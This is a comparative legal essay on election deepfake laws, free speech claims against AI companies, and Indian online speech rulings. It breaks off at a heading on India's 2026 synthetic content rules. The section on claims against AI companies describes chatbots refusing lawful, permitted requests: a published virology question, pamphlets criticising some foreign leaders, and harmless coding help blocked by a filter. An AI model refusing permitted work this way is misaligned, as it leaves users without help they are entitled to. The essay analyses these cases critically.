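Open-ended standards last longer than specific rules, but an official who dislikes a company can interpret them against it. Giving companies time to correct mistakes reduces that risk. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act originally gave businesses 90 days after a written warning to fix a violation before facing a penalty. The Ninth Circuit blocked this grace period in 2024 because its text depended on the invalid risk-assessment requirement, so NetChoice's successful challenge also removed it for the group's own members.

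Legislators can use numerical thresholds to define which companies an AI law covers, since a poor threshold does limited damage if someone reviews it every year. For testing and security, they can use general standards, because a detailed checklist would soon be out of date and little speech is at stake. Limits on what a model may say need the most precision, because a developer unsure what the law forbids can simply make the model refuse. A list of forbidden techniques for spreading a pathogen would miss new ones until someone updated it, but that would probably do less harm than refusals across much of biology.

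## Election deepfake laws in both traditions

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Several US states, South Korea and Brazil restrict deepfakes of candidates, while the EU requires labels. These laws are a good test of the two methods because they address the same problem and both traditions protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

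### Lies after *Alvarez*

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. A federal statute made this lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to three, with the six justices divided between two sets of reasons. Justice Kennedy's plurality of four held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. The plurality thought the government could expose liars by publishing a list of medal winners.

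Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, reached the same result using a test he called "proportionality" review, among other names. He asked whether the statute harmed speech more than its benefits justified, and whether a narrower statute would work. He noted that laws against lying usually require some specific harm, as fraud law does. Elections worried him because political lies can change how people vote and prosecuting those lies can change who wins.

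A deepfake law would have a better chance of surviving under Breyer's test than under strict scrutiny. Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that *Alvarez* did not establish that lies get as much protection as true speech, and that some courts might treat deepfakes differently. So far none have, and federal trial judges in California, Hawaii and Montana have all applied strict scrutiny. The state of California agreed that it was the right test.

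### California's two laws

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said things she never said. Governor Newsom wrote online that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes.

AB 2839 banned distributing realistic fake media about an election if it was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the content could sue. The law allowed satire only with a label in letters so large that they would often fill the screen.

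In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that AB 2839 failed strict scrutiny. He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, citing robocalls in a fake Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the 2024 primary. But he thought the state could use narrower options: rely on existing defamation laws, cover only lies about when, where and how to vote, or encourage fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert gave X's Community Notes and the chatbot Grok as examples of fact-checking that already worked at scale.

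Mendez also rejected the labeling requirement, saying a label "would kill the joke". He found the law vague as well. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger other voters, so nobody could tell in advance whether it would harm her. California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

Mendez's finding of viewpoint discrimination is less convincing. He based it on the law covering fakes that harm a candidate but not fakes that help one, yet defamation law also covers only harmful statements and is not generally considered one-sided. His argument that the state had narrower options is stronger, although a fake released the night before a vote leaves fact-checkers very little time. His injunction protects only the three named plaintiffs.

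The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). Mendez ruled against it too, finding in the final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California that it conflicts with Section 230, a federal statute that stops states from treating online services as the publisher of what their users post. He did not decide the free speech claims. The judgment protects X and the video site Rumble.

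The difference matters for other legislatures because Congress could allow takedown laws by amending Section 230 but could not overturn a First Amendment ruling that way. California appealed, and X's law firm, Cahill (2026), said in March that it had filed its brief.

### Minnesota's law, still untested

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent, and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, in the 90 days before an election. In 2024 the legislature added the 90 days before party nominating conventions and the absentee voting period. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. (The state's nudification law is separate.)

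Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had voted for it. Neither got a ruling on free speech. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Kohls v. Ellison*, explained that the law did not threaten Kohls because it covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he had labelled his video as parody.

Franson was at risk because she had shared Elon Musk's repost of the video on X, which did not label it a parody. There was evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought the video was realistic. But the court refused Franson an injunction because she had waited 16 months to ask for one. In March 2026, her lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

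X separately challenged Minnesota's law. In December 2025, a trial judge held that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim (FindLaw) and did not address its First Amendment claim (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). Minnesota has since asked the judge to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). No court appears to have blocked the law before the November 2026 midterms.

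### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February of each election year until the general election. It punished anyone who distributed realistic fake media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Distributors were immune if the media carried a label, but in a video the label had to stay on screen throughout, and media made from existing footage had to cite the original.

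The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, sued to challenge the Act. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of the governor holding signs, one reading "Satire and parody require labels". On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the Act in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez*, three days before it was due to apply again.

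Park accepted the state's interest as compelling, although the legislature had apparently not examined any deepfake that had affected an election. The Act failed because Hawaii had not shown that less restrictive measures would not be enough. The experts disagreed about whether corrections can counter a deepfake, but they agreed that teaching people to recognise fakes helps. The state's expert objected mainly that such teaching costs more than a ban. Hawaii also produced no evidence that its existing laws on defamation and election fraud were inadequate.

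The Act was also overbroad and vague. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it reached a private message to one person. It was vague because speakers had to guess at the risk a post posed to a candidate, and officials who disliked the post could judge that risk differently. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Calvert calls the ruling an important victory for satire. Hawaii did not appeal, and in May it agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025, since updated), a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Alliance Defending Freedom.

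The ruling closest to the midterms came from Montana, which required disclaimers on negative political adverts with AI-generated content (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)). A political committee had sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's election watchdog opened an investigation. On 16 September, a federal judge found that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint and probably failed strict scrutiny (AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). The order let the committee and its treasurer use AI-generated adverts in the 2026 election (Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*), but Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else.

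### South Korea, Brazil and the EU

South Korea goes further than any of these states. Since January 2024, its election law has banned campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote if they are hard to tell from reality. The ban applies even if the deepfake is labeled and the candidate agreed to it. Before the 90-day period, a label is enough to make such a deepfake legal. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign used an AI double of Yoon to answer voters' questions, which would now be a crime in the last 90 days. The ban applied to the local elections of June 2026.

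In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court writes the election rules and decides cases under them. In 2024 it banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, regardless of consent, and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the candidacy or the office. For the general election of October 2026, the court added a ban on new AI content showing candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content is labelled. It also barred AI companies from letting their systems recommend a candidate, even when a user asks. A US court would almost certainly strike down that last rule because it restricts what a chatbot may say about politics.

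The EU mostly relies on labels, as India does for synthetic media. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. For evidently satirical or artistic work, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, so the disclosure duty would cover the Babylon Bee but probably not O'Brien.

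A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It requires adverts to name their sponsor and the election they concern, and limits how advertisers target voters, but it does not ban false claims. Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply. A transparency rule can therefore reduce political speech a good deal without banning any of it.

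| Law | Main rule | Treatment of satire | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Ban | Allowed with a large label | Blocked for three plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Takedown by platforms | Exempt | Blocked for X and Rumble; on appeal |
| Minnesota | Ban for set periods | Outside the law if clearly labelled | No ruling on free speech |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Ban on unlabelled fakes | Same label as other fakes | Struck down |
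| South Korea | Ban for 90 days, labels before that | No exemption for realistic fakes | In force |
| Brazil | Ban, labels and takedown | No exemption for deepfakes | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Label | Lighter label | In force |

### The nearest rulings under proportionality

No court using proportionality appears to have decided whether an election deepfake law is constitutional. Brazil's electoral court applies rules on deepfakes, but that is weak evidence that they are constitutional because the court wrote them itself. Several courts have ruled on older laws about election lies and doctored footage, and governments lost some of those cases.

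In 2018, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court unanimously struck down a rule that had stopped broadcasters from using edited audio or video to ridicule candidates before elections. In 2023, it upheld the electoral court's power to make platforms remove plainly false election claims within two hours. A realistic satirical deepfake could fall under either ruling, because it mocks a candidate but could also be treated as a false claim.

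A 2018 French law lets a judge rule within 48 hours on false claims that people spread deliberately and on a massive scale before national elections. The Constitutional Council upheld the law, but only for claims that are manifestly false and manifestly threaten the fairness of the vote. It excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. The law therefore applies to very few claims, as the Council probably intended.

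In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that false election claims need a quick response, but held that judges must still examine the claims fairly. Polish election law gave courts 24 hours to decide whether campaign material was false. Zenon Brzeziński, a candidate in the 2006 local elections, had published a booklet criticising the local authorities. Polish judges treated his claims as lies because he had not proved them, and ordered him to apologise publicly and pay money to charity. The European Court found a violation of Article 10.

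### Bans, labels and takedown duties

A ban is the hardest of the three to justify under either method. South Korea's would be vulnerable at the necessity step, because the same statute treats labels as sufficient until 90 days before the vote. The government could reply that people remove labels, as happened with the Harris video. Kohls labelled it, but Musk reposted it without the label, and experienced politicians thought it was realistic. But this is a better argument for punishing people who remove labels than for banning an avatar that the candidate approved. The Korean Constitutional Court has been sceptical of long blackouts before, rejecting a 180-day ban on online campaigning in 2011.

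Label requirements do much better under proportionality review than under US doctrine. California compared its label to the "paid for by" notices on campaign adverts, which courts usually uphold, but Mendez replied that labelling a joke changes it. A smaller label would not have saved the law, because the requirement would still have applied to satirists and not to people who meant to deceive. The EU avoids that fault by requiring labels on all deepfakes, with a lighter requirement for satire. A US judge would still treat the EU rule as compelled political speech and apply strict scrutiny.

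Takedown duties work quickly, but they leave the first decision to a company with little reason to defend a user's video. A court applying proportionality review would look for a way to appeal removals and for penalties for bad-faith reports. In the US, Section 230 may defeat such duties before a judge considers these issues.

A much narrower US law could probably survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2018, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A ban on fake recordings of officials announcing the wrong polling date would fit that description. It would have covered the most harmful kind of robocall, but it would not cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

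### Satire and honest mistakes

A law can easily exempt obvious satire, since nobody believes it, but parody that some people take for the real thing is harder to handle. In both traditions, satirists' protection depends on how easily judges think the public is fooled. Mendez treated the Harris video as protected speech even though California had said that a voter could think it was real. A proportionality court could also protect that video, but it might be less willing to protect one that gave viewers no sign it was parody.

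Many people who spread a fake believe it. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer had received a suspended prison sentence for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper during the 1999 election. The paper reported that the president had died. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because the lawyer had not made the forgery and had doubted the story. In 2021, an Ontario court struck down a Canadian ban on certain false statements about candidates because Parliament had removed the word "knowingly", which extended the ban to honest mistakes.

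The 2023 text of Minnesota's law covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that a video was fake, so a campaign volunteer who shared a convincing clip too quickly could have committed a crime. The Ontario ruling suggests that a proportionality court would object to this standard as much as a US court would. Requiring actual knowledge would solve much of the problem, but it would also let some liars escape, because it is hard to prove what someone knew when they shared a video.

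## Free speech claims against AI companies that refuse or moderate

An AI company can refuse to make a campaign deepfake even where a court has struck down the state's ban on them, because the First Amendment binds the government and not private companies. US lawyers call this rule the state action doctrine. In Germany, and to varying degrees elsewhere, constitutional rights also influence disputes between private parties, which is known as horizontal effect.

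Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot how researchers made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The question is lawful and the answer is in published papers, but the chatbot refuses. The student rewords the question several times, and the company closes the account for suspected misuse. The student sues, claiming the company violated their right to free speech.

Some refusals are not about safety. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but not one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A legal rule that lets companies refuse a question about a virus on safety grounds may also let them refuse to write the pamphlet.

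### Why the claim fails in the US

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York requires cable companies to set aside channels that the public can use for free, first come, first served. New York City chose a private non-profit, MNN, to run Manhattan's channels. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film accusing MNN of neglecting East Harlem. MNN broadcast the film, received complaints and later suspended them.

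They lost 5–4 because MNN was not a state actor. The Court listed three main ways a private body can become one: it performs a function that traditionally only governments perform, the government compels the action, or the government acts jointly with it. Providing a place for speech does not meet the first test, since churches, schools and libraries had also run public access channels. Neither heavy regulation nor selection by the city made MNN a state actor. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, thought MNN became one when it agreed to run a public forum on the city's behalf.

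The student's claim is weaker than Halleck's because MNN had much closer ties to government than an ordinary AI company has. The company's size doesn't strengthen the claim. The conservative group PragerU sued after YouTube restricted access to several dozen of its videos, and the Ninth Circuit held that YouTube is a private forum despite its ubiquity, according to Justia's *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020). The developer may also have its own First Amendment right to decide what its model refuses.

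The student could sue for breach of contract instead, but terms of service usually give the company wide discretion. Section 230 can also defeat suits over closed accounts. Goldman's *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* discusses an artist who alleged that X had suspended seven of his accounts without warning, and who lost on that ground. Section 230 is a less obvious defence when the company's AI refuses to answer, because the answer would have been the company's own product. But the student would still have to identify a promise that the company broke.

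### When the government is behind the refusal

If a statute requires the refusal, the student can challenge the statute by suing the officials who enforce it. If the First Amendment covers the answer, the state then has to justify restricting it.

A court order can also count as government action. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to stalk and threaten her. OpenAI had already suspended the account on its own, which raised no First Amendment problem. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, Volokh (2026) thinks the order did raise one, partly because the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to object.

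Informal pressure, or "jawboning", is harder to classify. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, who had been New York's insurance and banking regulator. It alleged that Vullo had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the company stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not coerce companies in order to suppress its speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that help judges tell the difference:

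- the official's wording and tone
- the official's regulatory power over the company
- whether the company perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, reads *Vullo* as setting a categorical rule that an official violates the First Amendment by using any threat or promise to suppress protected speech, even if it is small or fails. Some lower courts had required pressure strong enough to "overwhelm" the company. The Supreme Court did not expressly reject those rulings and said it was breaking no new ground, so some judges may keep asking how strong the pressure was.

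In 2025, Missouri's attorney general threatened to use consumer protection law against several AI companies over how their chatbots ranked President Trump. Lakier told Platformer, in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, that his power to enforce that law does not entitle him to threaten companies with it to change what their chatbots say. Lakier also told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, in a column republished by The Spokesman-Review, that withholding federal money from companies whose chatbots give answers the government considers biased seems like unconstitutional jawboning.

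The student would struggle most to prove that the government caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court rejected the case 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* reports that Justice Barrett found no "concrete link" between officials' conduct and the restrictions the users complained of. Free Press also quotes her as noting that the platforms had "continued to exercise their independent judgment". So even if a failed threat violates the First Amendment, as Lakier argues, there may be no user who can sue over it.

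A chatbot user may find causation even harder to prove than a social media user does. A platform removes a post on a particular day, and a lawyer can compare that date with the dates of an official's emails, but a model's refusal may result from training that took place months earlier and had several purposes.

Users of Anthropic's Fable 5 have better evidence of government pressure than most. While the Commerce Department was restricting the model, Anthropic trained the filter that now blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Commerce then lifted the restrictions. But the government could reply that it wanted to stop a hacking technique, not to suppress lawful coding help. If a judge accepted that, *Vullo* would probably not help the users, because it concerns pressure meant to suppress protected speech.

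Plaintiffs who win on the law may still get no remedy. In 2025, an appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit because officials are immune from damages unless the law was clearly established when they acted. The March 2026 settlement of the *Murthy* litigation bars three federal agencies from coercing five social media platforms for ten years. It protects only the plaintiffs' accounts, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*, and none of the five platforms is a chatbot. The JAWBONE Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced in June 2026, would let people sue officials who coerce companies into acting against lawful speech. The bill expressly covers pressure on AI providers (McKinney 2026, *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*).

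### Horizontal effect in Germany

German law lets the student rely on constitutional rights even if no official was involved. The doctrine comes from *Lüth* (1958). Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor obtained an injunction under a civil law rule against deliberately harming others in an immoral way. The Constitutional Court overturned the injunction, holding that constitutional rights express values that affect all areas of law. Civil judges must therefore consider free expression when they interpret open terms such as "immoral".

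This effect is indirect. The student would still sue under contract law, and the judge would interpret the contract and the Civil Code in light of both sides' rights, including the company's freedom to run its business.

In the *Stadium Ban* decision (2018), the Constitutional Court applied the doctrine to exclusion from a private venue. After a clash between football fans in Duisburg, the home club banned a 16-year-old Bayern Munich supporter from stadiums across Germany for about two years. Prosecutors dropped the case against him. The court said that a private organiser who opens an event to the general public may not exclude people arbitrarily if exclusion seriously affects their participation in social life. The organiser must have a factual reason, normally hear the person first, and explain the decision on request. The fan still lost, because the facts justified a suspicion that he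 would cause trouble.

In 2021, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied similar reasoning to Facebook, which had deleted two users' hostile posts about migrants under its hate speech rules and temporarily blocked their accounts. The court said Facebook may ban speech that is not criminal if it has an objective reason. But its terms were invalid because they did not guarantee a fair procedure. Facebook had to tell users about a deletion at least afterwards, and about an account block in advance. In both cases, it had to give reasons, let the user respond, and then decide again. It could block an account without hearing the user first only in narrow exceptions set out in its terms. The court ordered Facebook to restore the posts.

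The student would have a good claim over the closed account if the company gave no warning and no reasons. The claim over the refused answer is weaker because the student wants the company to write something, whereas Facebook had deleted what its users wrote. Preventing the misuse of virology is also an objective reason to refuse. The company would find it harder to give an objective reason for refusing the pamphlet about Thailand's king, though it might cite risks to its staff or users in Thailand. A German court would also consider whether the student could easily switch to another chatbot, because the *Stadium Ban* reasoning depends partly on how much power the excluding party has.

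Bassini finds that national courts in Europe have not ruled consistently on whether users can assert free expression against platforms, so the German rulings are a poor guide to how a court in another country would rule.

### What Article 10 requires of states

The student cannot sue a company in the European Court of Human Rights, but can complain that the state failed in its duty to protect free expression. *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003) shows how limited that duty is. Mary Appleby and other residents of Washington, in north-east England, wanted to use a privately owned shopping centre to collect signatures against plans to build on a playing field, and the owner refused. The court found no violation, by six votes to one, because they could still campaign in the old town centre, go door to door or contact the press. It said the state might have to step in if a private owner's ban prevented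 any effective exercise of free expression, as in a town owned entirely by one company.

The court was more generous in *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008). A landlord had evicted an Iraqi family for refusing to take down a satellite dish, which they used to watch television in Arabic and Farsi. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the Swedish courts had upheld the eviction without giving enough weight to the family's right to receive information. The student could cite this case, since it also began as a private dispute over a contract. But the student would probably lose, because the student can read the published papers, while the family had few other ways to watch those channels and lost their home.

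### The Digital Services Act

EU legislation gives fundamental rights some effect between private parties (horizontal effect). Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires providers of intermediary services to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce restrictions in their terms, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach.

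It is unclear how much of a chatbot this covers. An intermediary carries, stores or helps people find information that others provide, while a chatbot writes its own answers. Article 14 also concerns restrictions on information that users provide. The student could argue that the prompt counts, but the company would reply that it restricted only its own answer. Closing an account that stores the student's uploaded files and conversations fits the text of Article 14 better.

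The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They see an argument that chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but that argument would not settle whether Article 14(4) covers a refusal in chat.

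From January 2027, OpenAI must assess its search service's effects on fundamental rights, minors and public security. Needless refusals could count as a harm in that assessment, along with dangerous answers.

### India's broader principle

In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), India's Supreme Court held by four votes to one that people can enforce the rights to free speech and to life and liberty against private parties. Justice Nagarathna disagreed and would generally have left private disputes to ordinary law.

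The majority's principle goes further than the German one because it does not depend on interpreting a contract or a statute. But the majority set no test for deciding when a private refusal violates free speech, so it is hard to say whether the student's claim would succeed. Only citizens hold the free speech right, so an Indian student could rely on it against a foreign AI company, but the company could not rely on it against the student.

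| Legal system | Refused question | Closed account |
|---|---|---|
| US, company acts alone | No constitutional claim | No constitutional claim |
| US, official pressure | Possible claim, but causation is hard to prove | Same, though an account closure is easier to date |
| Germany | Weak claim if the refusal has an objective reason | Good claim without notice, reasons and a hearing |
| Article 10 | Complaint against the state, which probably fails | Same |
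| DSA | Unclear whether Article 14(4) applies | Stronger claim, if the service is an intermediary |
| India | Claim possible in principle, with no settled test | Same |

### What a user's claim costs in safety

Horizontal effect gives the student a claim, but a successful claim could limit a developer's voluntary safety refusals. The limit would be fairly small if judges reviewed only the procedure for closing accounts. Even then, giving users detailed reasons could show an attacker which wording triggered a filter. Appeals can also go wrong. In the San Francisco case, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's safety systems had banned the man's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised to him. No court had ordered the reversal, and a company that expected banned users to sue might reverse more bans.

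The drawbacks are greater if judges review the refusals themselves. A developer doesn't know whether the person asking about ferrets is a student, and a court that later learns who asked may find the refusal unreasonable. If the same country also fines developers for dangerous answers, a developer could be liable for wrongly refusing or wrongly answering. The Federal Court of Justice reduced this problem by letting Facebook set stricter rules than the criminal law, and a court could give AI companies similar room on safety, though it would have less reason to do so for refusals like the one involving the pamphlet.

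The state action doctrine avoids these problems but leaves users with no constitutional remedy against the company, even if it blocks all criticism of a government whose favour it wants. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), warns that a broad reading of the case would put much modern censorship beyond the Constitution's reach, because governments increasingly act through private intermediaries. *Vullo* partly addresses that concern, but users still need evidence of government pressure, which officials and companies can keep private.

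US legislators could try to give users some of the procedural protection that German courts provide. The Florida and Texas laws at issue in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions to users. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this requirement was constitutional, but indicated that the answer depends on whether the explanations would unduly burden the platforms' own expression, as under *Zauderer*. A duty to explain account closures would be easier to defend on that test than a duty to explain every refusal, because account closures are far rarer than refusals.

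## How Indian courts review online speech rules

Under *Kaushal Kishor*, Indian citizens can enforce free speech against private parties, but most Indian disputes over online speech are about government orders. India is a useful test for AI law because its judges apply proportionality under a constitution that permits limits on speech only on the eight grounds in Article 19(2). The executive also has wide powers to block online content without going to court first.

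### From medical colleges to Kashmir

India's Supreme Court adopted the full proportionality test in *Modern Dental College v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2016). It applied the test to the state's controls on admissions and fees at private medical colleges and upheld them. The right at issue was the freedom to carry on an occupation, but the Constitution permits "reasonable restrictions" on both that freedom and speech.

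In *Puttaswamy* (2017), nine judges recognised a right to privacy. The leading opinion allowed the state to intrude on it only through a law with a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Justice Kaul added that there must be procedural guarantees against abuse. Such guarantees matter for online speech because officials often give platforms orders that the affected users never see.

India's Supreme Court applied proportionality to internet restrictions in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020). The government had cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019, and Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, could not publish her paper's Kashmir edition. The Court held that the Constitution protects speech made over the internet. It ruled out indefinite shutdowns and required the government to review its orders regularly and to publish them so that people could challenge them in court. But it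 told officials to review their own orders rather than restoring the connection itself, and high-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021.

### *Shreya Singhal* and its American sources

India's best-known ruling on online speech came before *Modern Dental College* and makes little use of proportionality. Section 66A of the Information Technology Act (IT Act) made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages, or false ones meant to cause "annoyance" or "inconvenience". In 2012, police arrested a young woman for complaining on Facebook that Mumbai had shut down after a politician's death, and arrested her friend for liking the post. Shreya Singhal, a student, challenged the section in court.

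In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act as vague and overbroad. Justice Nariman relied on US vagueness cases and distinguished discussion and advocacy from incitement, much as *Brandenburg* does. He also noted a difference that favours Indian speakers. A US government can defend a law with any sufficiently compelling interest, while an Indian government must justify it on a ground listed in Article 19(2), and the general public interest isn't one of them.

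The Court also upheld section 69A, which lets the central government block online content on listed grounds, because officials must give written reasons and a committee must review each request. It narrowed section 79(3)(b), under which a platform loses its safe harbour (its immunity for what users post) if it ignores an official notice about unlawful content. After *Shreya Singhal*, a platform needed to act only on a court order or government notice concerning matters within Article 19(2).

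### The government's fact-check unit

In April 2023, the government amended the IT Rules, which it makes under the IT Act. The amendment let the government set up a fact-check unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" posts about its own business. A platform that left such a post online risked its safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, arguing that it would stop political satirists like him from doing their work.

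In January 2024, two Bombay High Court judges split over an amendment to India's IT Rules that provided for a government fact-check unit. Justice Gautam Patel thought it "unthinkable" that one body could decide on its own what is false, according to Verdictum's *Bombay HC Delivers Split Verdict On Pleas Against IT Rules Amendment*. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld the amendment. ThePrint's *‘Censorship’ or ‘no impact on criticism of govt’* explains that she read it as leaving criticism and satire alone unless they were false or misleading. The government set up the unit anyway in March, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day.

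A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie in September 2024 and sided with Patel on several grounds:

- **No permitted aim.** Citizens have a right to free speech but no "right to truth", so the state cannot claim a duty to make sure they hear only the truth (Benwal (2024), in *Citizens Have Right To Free Speech*). Falsehood alone is not a ground in Article 19(2).
- **Vagueness.** The rule did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading".
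- **Unequal treatment.** The same statement could stay in a printed newspaper but not online.
- **Poor safeguards.** The rule would chill speech, and it lacked sufficient protection against abuse, BOOM reports.

Chandurkar also found that the rule failed the proportionality test and went beyond what the IT Act authorised. A bench that included Gokhale then formally struck down the rule, in line with the majority. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the question since.

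### The Sahyog portal

A year later, the Karnataka High Court took a very different view of official power in a case about Sahyog, a government portal. Officials have used it since October 2024 to send platforms removal notices under section 79(3)(b). X argued that only section 69A lets the government order blocking, and that Sahyog bypassed that section's safeguards. The government called the portal a tool for cooperation against unlawful content.

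On 24 September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's case in a 351-page judgment that called the Sahyog portal "an instrument of public good". BOOM's *Karnataka High Court Rejects X Corp’s Challenge to Sahyog Portal* reports that X could not rely on Article 19 because it is a foreign company and the article protects only citizens. Nagaprasanna also wrote that "American jurisprudential thought cannot be transplanted into the soil of Indian constitutional law" (Bose (2025), in *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil*). He added that US thinking had changed since *Reno v. ACLU*, a 1997 ruling against internet censorship that Nariman had cited.

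The Karnataka High Court judge's answer to *Shreya Singhal* was that it concerned an older set of rules, which the government replaced in 2021. This answer is weak because the Supreme Court had also narrowed section 79(3)(b) itself, which Parliament has not changed. A column in The Leaflet, *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*, accuses the court of paying "lip service" to the limits in Article 19.

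X appealed. To rebut the finding that it meant to defy Indian law, it said it had complied with 91 per cent of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025 (LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*). The compliance rate supports X's rebuttal, but it also suggests that users cannot rely much on platforms to resist official notices for them.

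DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers, also appealed. On 22 July 2026, the Supreme Court suspended both appeals and two related Bombay cases, one brought by Kamra, while it considers whether to hear them itself (Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*).

Other High Courts' rulings on blocking have been mixed. In June 2026, the Delhi High Court held that section 69A lets the government block an entire platform, in a case about Telegram and the rerun of a medical entrance exam. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, thinks the statute's text supports that reading but finds no limiting principle in the judgment. In October, the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police notice that had taken down a news company's Facebook page. It held that officials must send users a copy of such notices, even though the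 IT Rules don't state this requirement (Bar & Bench, *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*).

### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

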